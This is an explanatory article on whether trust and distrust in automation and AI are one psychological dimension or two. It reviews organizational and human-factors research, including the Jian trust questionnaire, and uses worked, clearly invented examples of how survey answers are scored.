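# Trust and distrust in automation: one dimension or two?

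## What it means for trust and distrust to be one dimension or two

Psychologists and engineers who research trust in automation study how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work. They first studied autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers, and now often study chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI). To measure trust in a system, they usually give people a questionnaire of favourable and unfavourable statements about it. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the answers to the unfavourable statements. Some treat distrust as the bottom of a single scale with full trust at the top, so that both kinds of statement measure the same thing from opposite ends. Others treat distrust as a separate attitude, which can be strong or weak whatever a person's level of trust.

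Whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two is partly a dispute about words, but it also involves claims about statistical patterns in large sets of answers and about what can go on in one person's mind. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

### Trust, distrust and neither

The most common definition of trust in AI research comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust is therefore only at issue when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something at stake. For example, a driver who lets the car steer itself on a motorway cannot be certain that it will keep its lane, and could be hurt if it does not.

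*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prominent definition of distrust by the organizational researchers Lewicki, McAllister and Bies: "confident negative expectations" about another's conduct. Lewicki and his co-authors had people in mind, and their account includes a readiness to suspect the other party of sinister intentions. Paaßen and colleagues point out that this part transfers badly to AI, where the reasons for distrust typically have nothing to do with ill will. Applied to machines, distrust is the expectation that a system will fail, mislead or do harm.

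Expecting harm is more than not expecting help, so a person can neither trust nor distrust someone. In *Trust and Distrust*, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz reports having neither attitude toward university colleagues when it comes to financial planning. There may be no evidence of their skill or honesty in that area. In logic, trust and distrust are then contraries and not contradictories. They cannot both hold at once, but both can be absent, just as a wall cannot be black all over and white all over but can be green. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, describes the possibility of being suspended between the two. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time, knowing nothing about what it can do, is in roughly that position.

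*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) includes this neutral state in its method. It defines distrust as active suspicion. The researchers asked crowdworkers to read Reddit posts about generative AI and label each one as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Five people read each post, and the researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three of them agreed. It is hard to see how a single scale from distrust to trust could separate "both" from "neither", since posts of either kind would fall somewhere in the middle.

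### Attitude, reliance and calibration

Trust and distrust are attitudes, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but do not have time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decision-making with AI, that people may also have to rely on a system they do not greatly trust.

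Refusing to rely on automation does not necessarily show distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Such operators may not expect the machine to do any harm. Records of who used a system therefore cannot show whether one attitude or two lay behind the choice, and researchers have mostly looked for the answer in questionnaires.

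Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how trustworthy the system is. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little leads people to leave good systems unused. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, trusted a faulty navigation system too much, failed to notice the fault for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See call too little trust "distrust", but this is different from expecting a system to cause harm, since someone can slightly underrate an excellent autopilot without expecting it to do any damage.

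### How a questionnaire measures an attitude

Nobody can observe trust directly. Psychologists call an unobservable quantity like this a construct, and they estimate it by asking people how far they agree with a list of short statements, called items, often on a scale from 1 to 7. As Scharowski and Perrig (2023) explain in *Distrust in (X)AI*, this method assumes that the level of the construct causes the answers. If a person agrees strongly with favourable statements, the researcher infers that trust made them do so.

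One of their example items is "The AI-system is reliable". A researcher can turn it into a negative item by writing "The AI-system is unreliable", but must reverse-score the negative item before averaging the two. On a scale from 1 to 7 this means subtracting the answer from 8, so someone who answers 6 to "reliable" and 2 to "unreliable" scores 6 on both. Reverse scoring assumes that rejecting an unfavourable statement amounts to accepting a favourable one. That seems safe enough for "reliable" and "unreliable", but less so for "I trust this system" and "I am suspicious of this system", since a newcomer might reasonably reject both.

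### Two views, and two ways to score the same answers

On the one-dimension view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, so more of one means less of the other. On the two-dimension view, each runs from low to high and can vary separately, so a person might be high on one, both, or neither. Visser and colleagues distinguish low trust, which means not expecting benefit, from high distrust, which means expecting harm.

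A single scale can have a neutral middle, so a neutral state does not by itself favour the two-dimension view. Paaßen and colleagues describe an intermediate model of this kind, in which trust and distrust remain opposites but have a neutral zone between them. However, a single scale cannot record why somebody is in the middle.

Whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two matters when researchers score a questionnaire. AI researchers most often use the Jian scale, a 12-item questionnaire about automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its first five items express distrust and the other seven express trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers reverse-score the distrust items and average all 12 into one trust score, while others don't reverse them and report two scores. Each of the five invented respondents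 below gives one answer to all the trust items and one answer to all the distrust items.

| Respondent | Trust score | Distrust score | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented user | 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Wary regular user | 6 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Person who ticks the midpoint throughout | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Newcomer with no basis for a view | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Disappointed user | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |

The three people in the middle have little in common, yet their single scores lie within 0.7 of a point of one another. Scharowski and colleagues object that a single score does not show whether a given value comes from distrust or from not knowing enough about the system. The objection matters only if real respondents differ in these ways. If nobody answers like the wary regular user, and one extra question would identify the newcomers, the second score adds little.

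### Meaning, ratings and minds

The question of whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two can mean several things. It can mean whether the two words are opposites in meaning, or whether ratings from many people form one factor or two. A factor is an unobserved variable assumed to cause the answers to a group of items. The question can also mean whether one person can both trust and distrust the same system, for the same task, at the same moment.

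Research on happiness and sadness shows that people can feel two emotions at once even if they judge them to be opposites. When people rate how similar emotion words are, "happy" and "sad" are near-perfect opposites. But Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, surveyed people at an Ohio cinema showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a tragicomic film about a father and son in a concentration camp. Of those going in, 10% said they felt both happy and sad at that moment, compared with 44% of those coming out. The share who said they felt both calm and tense hardly changed, so the film had not simply made people more inclined to say yes.

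Larsen and colleagues first asked a yes-or-no question ("Do you feel happy?") and only then asked how happy, because earlier work had shown that people given a scale from "not happy" to "happy" read its lower end as sadness. Trust questionnaires have the same ambiguity. Someone who answers 1 to "I am confident in the AI" might simply lack confidence in it or might be actively suspicious of it.

The analogy supports only a limited conclusion, because emotions are not attitudes towards machines and the 44% includes people who felt only slightly happy and slightly sad. Larsen and colleagues also discuss an earlier diary-style study in which positive and negative emotions often occurred together at moderate levels but excluded each other at high levels. High trust and high distrust might therefore not occur together, even if milder mixtures were common.

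Trust and distrust can be strongly negatively correlated across a group even if some people in it report high levels of both. Suppose 20 people rate their trust and distrust of a system from 1 to 7. Nine give trust 6 and distrust 2, nine give trust 2 and distrust 6, and two give 6 for both. The correlation is about −0.82, where −1 would mean that one rating falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Someone who saw only the correlation would probably conclude that trust and distrust are opposites, and would miss the two people who rated both highly.

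In another hypothetical group of 30 people, ten give trust 6 and distrust 1, ten give trust 1 and distrust 6, and ten have no basis for a view and give 1 for both. Nobody is high on both, but the correlation is only −0.5. Larsen and colleagues credit the emotion researchers Russell and Carroll with the general point that states that exclude each other produce an L-shaped pattern on a graph, which gives a correlation well short of −1. If these 30 people had answered several trust items and several distrust items in the same pattern, an analysis would find two factors even though nobody was high on both. Scharowski and Perrig describe how a second factor can also appear solely because respondents misread or overlook negative wording.

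In real data, the correlation can fall between these two invented ones. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of AI systems and found a correlation of −0.70 between their trust and distrust scores on the Jian scale. A correlation of that size could occur whether or not some people scored high on both.

Many examples of trust and distrust coexisting involve two tasks. Scharowski and colleagues imagine a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks the scientific references it supplies. Paaßen and colleagues similarly think it appropriate to trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it on others. Both attitudes are sensible, but a defender of the one-dimension view can accommodate them by rating trust in the chatbot at 6 for poems and 2 for references on the same scale. D'Cruz, drawing on Ullmann-Margalit, holds that nobody can trust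 and distrust another person on the same matter. This is a claim about the concepts, so a survey of attitudes toward different tasks could not refute it.

A harder case involves only one task. A lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a long file, fully expecting the summary both to save an afternoon and to contain an invented citation. The lawyer seems to have high trust and high distrust in the same system, for the same task, at the same time. A defender of a single dimension can reply that the lawyer trusts the chatbot's speed and distrusts its accuracy. That reply is fair, but if every apparent counterexample can be divided this way, the claim that nobody both trusts and distrusts a system on the same matter becomes true by definition. It then no longer predicts anything about how people will answer a questionnaire about the system as a whole.

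## The argument in organizational research for two constructs, and the replies

Since the 1990s, organizational researchers have argued over much the same question about trust and distrust in colleagues, managers and business partners. Most treated distrust as very low trust, and few studied it separately. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, searched 15 major management journals for work on distrust from 1960 to 2013 and found only 68 papers.

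Researchers who wanted to separate trust from distrust made claims of different strength. Luhmann, and later Sitkin and Roth, made weaker claims, such as that distrust has its own causes or its own emotions. In 1998, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies made the stronger claim that someone can strongly distrust a person they also strongly trust.

### The case for a separate construct

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that dealings with other people can turn out in more ways than anyone can think through, and that trust and distrust both reduce this complexity. He called them "functional equivalents". According to Scharowski and Perrig, someone who trusts disregards the bad outcomes and accepts the risk, while someone who distrusts concentrates on them and takes protective action. A manager who trusts a supplier places the order and stops thinking about late delivery, while one who distrusts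 the supplier writes penalties into the contract and keeps a second supplier in reserve. Both can then get on with other work, whereas a manager with neither attitude still has to decide what to do.

If Luhmann is right, distrust is more than a lack of trust, because a lack of trust would not reduce the complexity. This does not show that anyone can use both methods on the same risk, since ignoring late delivery and guarding against it look like alternatives. Scharowski and Perrig count Luhmann among the main founders of the two-dimension view, but Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and Distrust: Polar Opposites, or Independent but Co-existing?*, cite him for the idea that trust and distrust are opposites and so unlikely to occur together.

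Sitkin and Roth proposed in 1993 that trust and distrust have different causes. Their account, as summarised in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings* (Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues, 2024), is that trust depends on whether people expect someone to be able to do a task, and distrust on whether they think that person's values clash with their own. If a colleague hands in a weak report, others will trust that colleague less with reports, but probably just as much with the petty cash. If they find out that the colleague thinks inventing data is acceptable, they will start to worry about the petty cash too. On this account, distrust tends to spread from one area to others, and better performance would not remove it because it comes from a perceived clash of values rather than from poor performance.

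Verhoest and colleagues cite some evidence that fits this argument, from experiments in which people repaired trust more easily after a failure of ability than after a failure of integrity. But they also cite Cho, a marketing researcher who expected a seller's ability to do more to reduce distrust than to build trust, which is nearly the reverse.

In *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities*, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) argued that people can trust and distrust the same person at the same time. They rejected the assumption, behind most earlier work, that people bring their attitudes toward another person into balance. They described working relationships as "multiplex", meaning that the same two people deal with each other on many different matters. Over time, each has good experiences on some matters, which give reasons to expect help, and bad experiences on others, which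 give reasons to expect harm. Neither set of reasons cancels the other, so both can accumulate. Lewicki and his co-authors compared this to the way people can both like and dislike someone, or both love and hate them.

If trust and distrust can each be low or high, four combinations are possible. Saunders et al. and Verhoest et al. describe what the framework predicts for each combination.

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
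|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A record of productive dealings. The person expects good treatment and willingly becomes vulnerable again. | Good experiences on some matters and bad ones on others. The person pursues shared goals but keeps monitoring the points of weakness. |
| **Low trust** | A casual, arm's-length acquaintance. The person has no firm expectations, and should move to another cell on learning more. | Scepticism and cynicism. The person expects harm and avoids becoming vulnerable, so working together is very hard. |

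"Low" here means that the attitude is absent, not that there is a little of it. Lewicki and his co-authors expected high trust to bring feelings of hope, faith and confidence, and high distrust to bring fear, scepticism and cynicism. Their boldest prediction was that high trust with high distrust, the top right cell, might be the most common condition in multiplex working relationships. They also suggested that researchers had overestimated how common high trust with low distrust was.

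McKnight and Chervany added in 2001 that distrust is more emotional than trust. In their account, trust is calm and assured, while distrust comes with fear, worry and wariness, and so has more impact. Brain-imaging researchers later looked for the same difference. McKnight and Chervany also argued that a person can believe in someone and still keep some distrust as a back-up. Scharowski and Perrig repeat their example of Roosevelt and Stalin, who cooperated in the Second World War while both trusting and distrusting each other.

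### Schoorman, Mayer and Davis's objections

In 2007 Schoorman, Mayer and Davis defended the one-dimension view. In their 1995 model, one of the most widely used models of trust, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, and it depends on judgements of that person's ability, benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to principles one finds acceptable). The three researchers equated distrust with a complete lack of trust. As Saunders and colleagues report, they found "no credible evidence" that distrust is a separate concept.

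One objection from Schoorman and his co-authors was that a separate concept of distrust is redundant. They pointed out that McKnight and Chervany's models of trust and distrust were identical except for the words "trust" and "distrust". A general disposition to trust was "faith in humanity", and a general disposition to distrust was "suspicion of humanity". Both models used the same four underlying beliefs about the other person. McKnight and Chervany had also written that trust and distrust are separate constructs and opposites of each other. Schoorman and his co-authors replied that if they are opposites, little is gained by studying them separately.

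This objection is serious for McKnight and Chervany's models but weaker against Lewicki's argument, because opposites in meaning can still occur together. Some of Larsen and colleagues' cinemagoers, for example, felt happy and sad at the same time.

According to Scharowski and Perrig, Schoorman and his co-authors also objected that researchers who claimed to measure distrust had only reversed questions about trust. Asking whether a manager is "not dependable" still measures dependability, so the answers cannot show that distrust is a separate construct. This objection removes some of the evidence for two constructs but does not support a single construct. To settle the matter, researchers would need questions written specifically to measure whether people expect harm.

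The 1995 model can accommodate Sitkin and Roth's proposal fairly easily. It already counts unacceptable principles as low integrity, so a clash of values lowers trust, and may lower it further and in more areas than a weak report does. Differences in emotion do not establish that there are two constructs either, because trust and distrust could feel different and change at different speeds while lying on one scale. A bank balance, for example, is a single number, but an overdraft brings fees and worry that a healthy balance does not, and most people can empty an account faster than they can fill it.

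Trust and distrust can both be absent, just as a bank balance can be zero. D'Cruz, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts university colleagues as financial planners. This is a problem for the claim that a complete lack of trust is distrust. The one-dimension view therefore needs a neutral zone in the middle of the scale, which the 2007 version did not have.

### Can the argument survive the domain reply?

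Schoorman, Mayer and Davis also replied directly to Lewicki that trust in their model is specific to a domain, meaning a particular kind of task or matter. Their example was a colleague you trust to produce excellent research but would never put in front of senior executives, because the colleague presents very badly. One scale can describe this with two ratings, one for each task, as it could for the chatbot trusted with poems but not with references. They accepted that a relationship can contain both trust and distrust in this sense, but they thought that feeling both towards someone in general was unlikely and impossible to sustain.

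The reply works well against the argument as Lewicki and his co-authors stated it. They assume that relationships cover many matters, and they describe a person with high trust and high distrust as having good expectations on some matters and bad ones on others. Schoorman and his co-authors describe the same situation with one scale and two ratings. The wartime alliance divides the same way, since Roosevelt could trust Stalin to keep fighting Germany and distrust Stalin's plans for Poland.

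In 2017, Lewicki wrote with Guo and Lumineau that the 1998 article had concentrated on evidence for coexistence and only "shed some light" on how trust and distrust are related. Verhoest and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues listed four situations in which the two can coexist. In three of these, the attitudes concern different domains, different people or units within an organization, or different moments, so no one trusts and distrusts the same party on the same matter at the same time. In the fourth, which is more promising for the two-construct argument, the two judgements may involve different dimensions, such as ability and motive.

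A patient might know that their surgeon is the most skilful in the region but rushes the last operation of the day, which is theirs. Both facts bear on the same operation. A defender of one dimension would say that the patient weighs them and reaches one overall willingness to go ahead, as the 1995 model combines three judgements into one attitude. A defender of two would say that the patient's confidence and fear both remain after the weighing, and that the patient will go ahead but ask for a second surgeon to be present. Another patient, who knows nothing about the surgeon, might be equally willing to go ahead but not ask for a second surgeon. If such patients regularly behave differently, a single trust score misses something that matters. Neither the 1998 argument nor the domain reply shows whether they do.

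The case for two constructs also has an internal tension. In Sitkin and Roth's account, distrust spreads from one area to the rest of a relationship. Lewicki's top right cell, where trust and distrust are both high, requires distrust to stay where it began, because otherwise it would displace the trust. Verhoest and colleagues note that distrust can sometimes be confined to one domain, so the two accounts may describe different cases. Even so, anyone who relies on both has to explain when distrust spreads.

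Lewicki's claim about frequency is easier to test. If high trust combined with high distrust is the most common condition at work, researchers who ask employees about their employer should find it easily.

### What employees report

Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill looked for it in two English local councils that were going through restructuring. One, which they call County, had about 4,400 employees, a top rating from government auditors and no compulsory redundancies. The other, District, had about 600 employees, many of whom had resented extensive restructuring and forced job losses. The researchers chose these two councils in order to meet both trusting and distrustful people.

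The researchers gave each employee 49 cards, each naming a feeling, and asked which ones the employee felt about the changes. The cards included "trusting" and "distrustful", but the researchers did not mention trust beforehand. Employees first set aside the cards for feelings they did not have. From the rest, they picked the feelings they felt strongly, and then the three they felt most strongly. They then explained their choices in an interview of about an hour. The researchers excluded eight people who had different targets in mind, such as an immediate manager for one feeling and the whole organization for the other, which left 56.

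| | Not distrustful | Distrustful to some extent | Strongly distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly trusting** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Trusting to some extent** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| **Not trusting** | 11 | 11 | 7 |

Nobody reported both strong trust and strong distrust. If one employee in ten had felt both, a random sample of 56 would include no such person only about three times in a thousand, so this combination is very unlikely to have been the most common one in these councils. Only one person, a manager at District, felt both to some extent. The manager thought the council had handled redundancies fairly but had withheld information. Saunders and colleagues could not decide whether this was trust and distrust about the same matter or about two different ones, because that depends on whether "managing the change" counts as one matter or two.

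The study has limits. Most of the employees were in junior or middle positions, but Lewicki and his co-authors expected senior people to be the most likely to hold both attitudes. The pack of cards that the employees sorted also contained two words that look like opposites, which may have discouraged them from keeping both. But Larsen and colleagues' cinemagoers gave mixed answers despite being given opposite words.

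Saunders and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust rarely coexist but are separate constructs, partly because of the 11 employees who felt neither. Those employees are evidence against the 2007 claim that a complete lack of trust is distrust, but they are consistent with a single scale that has a neutral zone. Such a scale predicts that nobody feels both trust and distrust, and this was true of 55 of the 56 employees in the table.

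Their other reason was that trust and distrust came with different expectations and feelings. In the interviews, employees often traced distrust to injustice or harm, and a lack of trust to incompetent leadership, roughly as Sitkin and Roth would expect. The feelings on Lewicki's list fit the interviews less well. Only three of the seven strongly distrustful employees felt fearful, and five of the 11 who were distrustful to some extent also felt hopeful. Nine of the ten strongly trusting employees said they were vigilant, although vigilance was supposed to be a sign of distrust. One, a technician, explained that trusting colleagues still meant holding "a little back just to make sure".

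### Surveys of trust in institutions

In *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains*, PytlikZillig, Hamm and colleagues (2016) analysed four much larger American surveys about public institutions, which together covered 12 concepts related to trust. Most of the concepts were favourable, such as competence, care and fairness. Two were unfavourable: bias and "cynical beliefs", such as the belief that the institution does not protect one's interests. The researchers compared several ways of grouping the survey items into factors to see which best reproduced the pattern of answers.

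| Respondents | Institution | Correlation of unfavourable with favourable factors |
|---|---|---|
| 702 students | City police | −0.39 to −0.41 |
| 890 residents | City government | −0.76 to −0.87 |
| 645 rural landowners | Game and parks commission | −0.49 to −0.74 |
| 399 adults across the country | Their state government | −0.46 to −0.80 |

In three of the four surveys, dividing beliefs about the institution into favourable and unfavourable fitted the answers better than dividing them into beliefs about ability and warmth. The exception was the survey of city residents, which had only one unfavourable concept. PytlikZillig and colleagues observe that the better fit in the other three agrees with theories that separate trust from distrust.

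This is weak support, though, because the best-fitting grouping in every survey gave each concept its own factor, even where two concepts were almost indistinguishable. Among the landowners, competence and fairness had separate factors that correlated at 0.94. The size of the correlations is therefore more informative than whether the factors are separate. The correlations between favourable and unfavourable beliefs range from moderate for the students to strong for the city residents, so the relation does not seem to be fixed. PytlikZillig and colleagues suggest that the students, who were answering for course credit, may have paid less attention, which would weaken the correlation.

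The researchers also warn that they had confounded meaning with wording, because only the unfavourable concepts had mainly negative items. People who tend to agree with any statement would make the two groups of items look more separate than they are. Wording seems to have mattered in the police survey. One of the three items for honesty, a favourable concept, was that the police lacked integrity. After reverse scoring, that item had a loading of only 0.46 on the favourable factor, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for the other two. (A loading shows how closely an item follows its factor, with 1 as the usual maximum.) In the survey of city residents, a similar item had a loading of 0.82 on its honesty factor, so negative wording did not always have this effect.

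Verhoest and colleagues compare three positions in public governance research: that trust and distrust form one dimension, that they form one dimension with a neutral zone, and that they form two dimensions. If there is one dimension, everyone should lie near a diagonal on a graph of trust against distrust, with a correlation close to −1. If that dimension has a neutral zone, people should form an L-shape along the two axes, with a moderate to strong correlation. If there are two dimensions, people can appear anywhere on the graph, including the corner where both are high, and the correlation should be weak or absent.

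The study used answers from 752 people in nine countries who dealt professionally with a regulator of finance, food safety or data protection. They included politicians, civil servants, compliance managers and consumer associations. Respondents rated their trust in the regulator from 0 to 10. To measure distrust, they also rated from 0 to 10 how watchful their organization should be that the regulator's actions did not harm it. Both questions concerned the regulator's main task, to keep respondents thinking about the same domain.

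Answers fell in all parts of the graph, and quite a few people rated both trust and distrust high. After the researchers controlled for country, type of organization and personal characteristics, the correlation between the two was only −0.19. Random error in single questions pulls correlations towards zero, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation this weak. Even if half the variation in each answer were error, the corrected correlation would be only about −0.37.

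It is more doubtful that the second question measured distrust. A compliance manager at a bank may consider the regulator honest and competent, and still think the bank should watch it closely because its decisions can cost the bank a lot of money. Respondents' views of the regulator's ability, benevolence and integrity had a combined correlation of 0.57 with trust but only −0.11 with watchfulness. Verhoest and colleagues take this as further evidence that trust and distrust are distinct. One would also expect this result if watchfulness depended mostly on the regulator's power over the respondent's organization.

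Verhoest and colleagues concede that the domain reply may apply to their own data too. Respondents may have trusted the regulator in some of its activities and distrusted it in others, even though the survey named one main task. More specific questions might then have shown that trust and distrust are opposites with neutral ground between them, so the researchers do not rule out that position.

The two European studies probably got different results largely because they measured distrust differently. Saunders and colleagues asked employees whether they felt distrustful, and found one person in 56 who felt both trust and distrust. Verhoest and colleagues asked about watchfulness, and found many people with both attitudes. Few of the strongly trusting council employees chose the card "wary and watchful", but nearly all of them chose "vigilant". If vigilance had been the measure of distrust,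 most of these contented employees would have counted as having high trust and some distrust.

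## How the standard automation questionnaire came to treat distrust as the opposite of trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposites in the questionnaire they published in 2000. They based this on how people rated words, not machines. Many researchers who use the questionnaire have also treated the two as opposites.

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes the three studies behind the questionnaire. Earlier researchers had assumed that trust and distrust were opposites, but nobody had tested this, and the team did not take it for granted. One member of the team, Drury, had recently worked on a study of seating which found that comfort and discomfort involve different factors. The same might have been true of trust and distrust, so the team modelled its own work on the seating study.

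### Three studies of words

In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust. They also marked each of 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri as positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated. The researchers added 38 words from the students' descriptions. They dropped 60 words because most of the students thought them unrelated to trust or disagreed about whether the relation was positive or negative. They report that this left 96 words, although their figures would leave 116.

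This screening may have slightly favoured the one-dimension view. The students marked how each word related to trust, but not how it related to distrust. The researchers would probably have dropped any word that was closely tied to distrust but had little to do with trust, even though such words would be the best evidence that distrust is a separate concept. Some could still have been among the 38 additions, because the students had described distrust as well as trust.

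The second study tested whether trust and distrust were opposites. The researchers divided 120 students into six groups. Three groups rated how each word related to trust and the other three rated how it related to distrust, so no student rated the words for both. The scale had seven points, from negatively related to positively related. In each set of three, one group thought about trust or distrust in general, one about trust or distrust in people, and one about trust or distrust in automated systems.

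The researchers then averaged the ratings for each word and compared the trust averages with the distrust averages. The correlation was −0.96 for trust in general, −0.95 for trust between people and −0.95 for trust in automated systems. A correlation of −0.95 means that one set of averages accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other, since 0.95 squared is about 0.90. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, and that any other factors could explain at most 10% of the variation in the trust ratings.

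Jian and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each set of averages to see how far a word's distrust rating fell for each point its trust rating rose. The slope was −1.01 for automated systems but only −0.79 for people, so a word 2 points above neutral for trust between people was only about 1.6 points below neutral for distrust. They suggest that the slope was flatter for people because the students found it unpleasant to think about distrusting them. The flatter slope is not evidence of a second dimension, because the averages still lay close to a line, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures rise at different rates but measure the same thing.

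### What the correlation measures

Each data point in these correlations is a word, not a person. The correlations show that words with a strong positive relation to trust have a strong negative relation to distrust. They do not show whether people who trust a particular machine also distrust it, because none of the students rated a particular machine.

In the invented example below, one group rates from −3 to +3 how four words relate to trust, and another group rates how the same words relate to distrust. Four drivers then rate from 1 to 7 how well each word describes their reaction to the same lane-keeping system.

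| Word | Relation to trust | Relation to distrust | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C | Driver D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | +3 | −3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Confident | +2 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Wary | −2 | +2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Deceptive | −3 | +3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The two columns of word ratings have a correlation of −1, which makes the words perfect opposites. But the drivers' trust scores (6, 6, 2 and 2) and distrust scores (2, 6, 2 and 6) have a correlation of zero, even though all four drivers could agree with every word rating. Driver B, for example, may have found that the system holds the lane very well but sometimes switches itself off while the dashboard still shows it as on. Driver B knows that "reliable" is a reason for trust and "deceptive" is a reason for distrust, and thinks both words describe the system.

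Real drivers may not answer like this. If most of them resembled A and D, their trust and distrust scores would be strongly negatively correlated too. But the word ratings cannot show how many drivers resemble B or C. The 10% limit applies only to how far the words' average trust ratings can depart from a mirror image of their distrust ratings, not to drivers' scores.

The result is strong evidence about what the words mean. Different people rated trust and distrust, so nobody could have produced the pattern by reversing their own earlier answers. But "happy" and "sad" are also opposites in meaning, yet many of the cinemagoers in Larsen and colleagues' study felt both at the same time.

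Jian and colleagues also concluded that researchers did not need separate questionnaires for trust and distrust, which "greatly simplifies scale design". This follows only if people's ratings of systems show the same pattern as their ratings of words, which none of the three studies tested. A conference paper from the same university, *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* (1998), had likewise concluded from a study of the concepts that trust and distrust can be considered opposites.

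### From 30 words to 12 statements

For the third study, the researchers kept the 15 words most positively related to trust and the 15 most negatively related. They asked 30 new participants to each rate the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of these words, from "totally different" to "almost the same", which took one to two hours. Only ten of the participants rated the pairs with trust between people and automated systems in mind.

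Before using the similarity ratings, Jian and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the word ratings from the second study. They found eight factors for automated systems, the largest of which explained only 14% of the variation. A single dimension would ideally have produced one large factor, with trust words at one end and distrust words at the other. Three of the eight factors set trust words against distrust words, three contained only trust words, and two contained only distrust words. "Distrust" and "mistrust" ended up in different factors.

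This does not contradict the correlation of −0.95, which compares the words' average ratings. A factor analysis ignores those averages and describes how the raters disagreed, by looking for words that the same raters placed unusually high or unusually low.

The eight factors do not support the two-dimension view either. The researchers kept adding factors until they had explained at least 75% of the variation, a rule that tends to produce many factors. They also had few raters, perhaps 20 in each group, for so many words. They themselves found the factors hard to interpret, so they turned to the similarity ratings.

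They grouped the words by similarity using cluster analysis, which starts with each word on its own, joins the two most similar, and keeps joining words and groups until all of them are in one tree. The last two branches to join were a group of trust words and a group of distrust words, whether participants had been thinking about automated systems, people or trust in general.

Both views predict this split, because people had to rate two words as "totally different" on the answer scale whether they thought the words were opposites or unrelated. The researchers had also taken their 30 words only from the two extremes, which made two large groups likely from the start.

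Jian and colleagues turned the tree into a questionnaire by cutting it lower down, where it had about as many branches as the factor analysis had groups of words. This gave 12 clusters, five on the distrust side and seven on the trust side. They wrote one statement for each cluster, so the questionnaire has five distrust items and seven trust items.

| Item | Statement, shortened | Words in the cluster |
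|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony |
| 2 | It behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal |
| 3 | I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs | distrust, mistrust, suspicion |
| 4 | I am wary of it | beware |
| 5 | Its actions will have a harmful outcome | cruel, harm |
| 6 | I am confident in it | assurance, confidence |
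| 7 | It provides security | security |
| 8 | It has integrity | honor, integrity |
| 9 | It is dependable | fidelity, loyalty |
| 10 | It is reliable | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy |
| 11 | I can trust it | entrust |
| 12 | I am familiar with it | familiarity |

Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The distrust items come first. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire itself could bias people's answers.

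The step from words to statements is the least documented part of the work. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires about human-robot interaction, judge that the Jian scale meets six of their 13 criteria for developing a scale. They point out that the researchers tested words but published statements, did not report how they turned the words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. The statements can differ greatly in meaning from the words they represent. For example, "the system is reliable" stands for a cluster that includes "love" and "friendship".

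The reviewers also noticed that the 12 clusters seem to be those for trust between people, not trust in automation. In the 1998 report, the clusters behind the 12 items match the tree diagram labelled as trust between people, but the text's description of the automation clusters fits the same diagram, so the captions of two diagrams were probably swapped.

Item 12 measures familiarity with the system. The students in the first study had marked "familiarity" as unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. In the second study it was among the five words most related to trust in automated systems, and in the third it formed a cluster of its own. The finished questionnaire counts familiarity towards trust, so a person who has learned from years of use that a system is bad gets a higher trust score for being familiar with it.

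### Two ways of scoring the answers

The 1998 report has no scoring instructions. According to Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, the instructions in the 2000 article are to reverse-score the five distrust items and add up all 12. The other seven are trust items, so they make up 58% of the total.

Other researchers report separate trust and distrust scores. One reason to do so is that later factor analyses mostly found two factors in people's answers.

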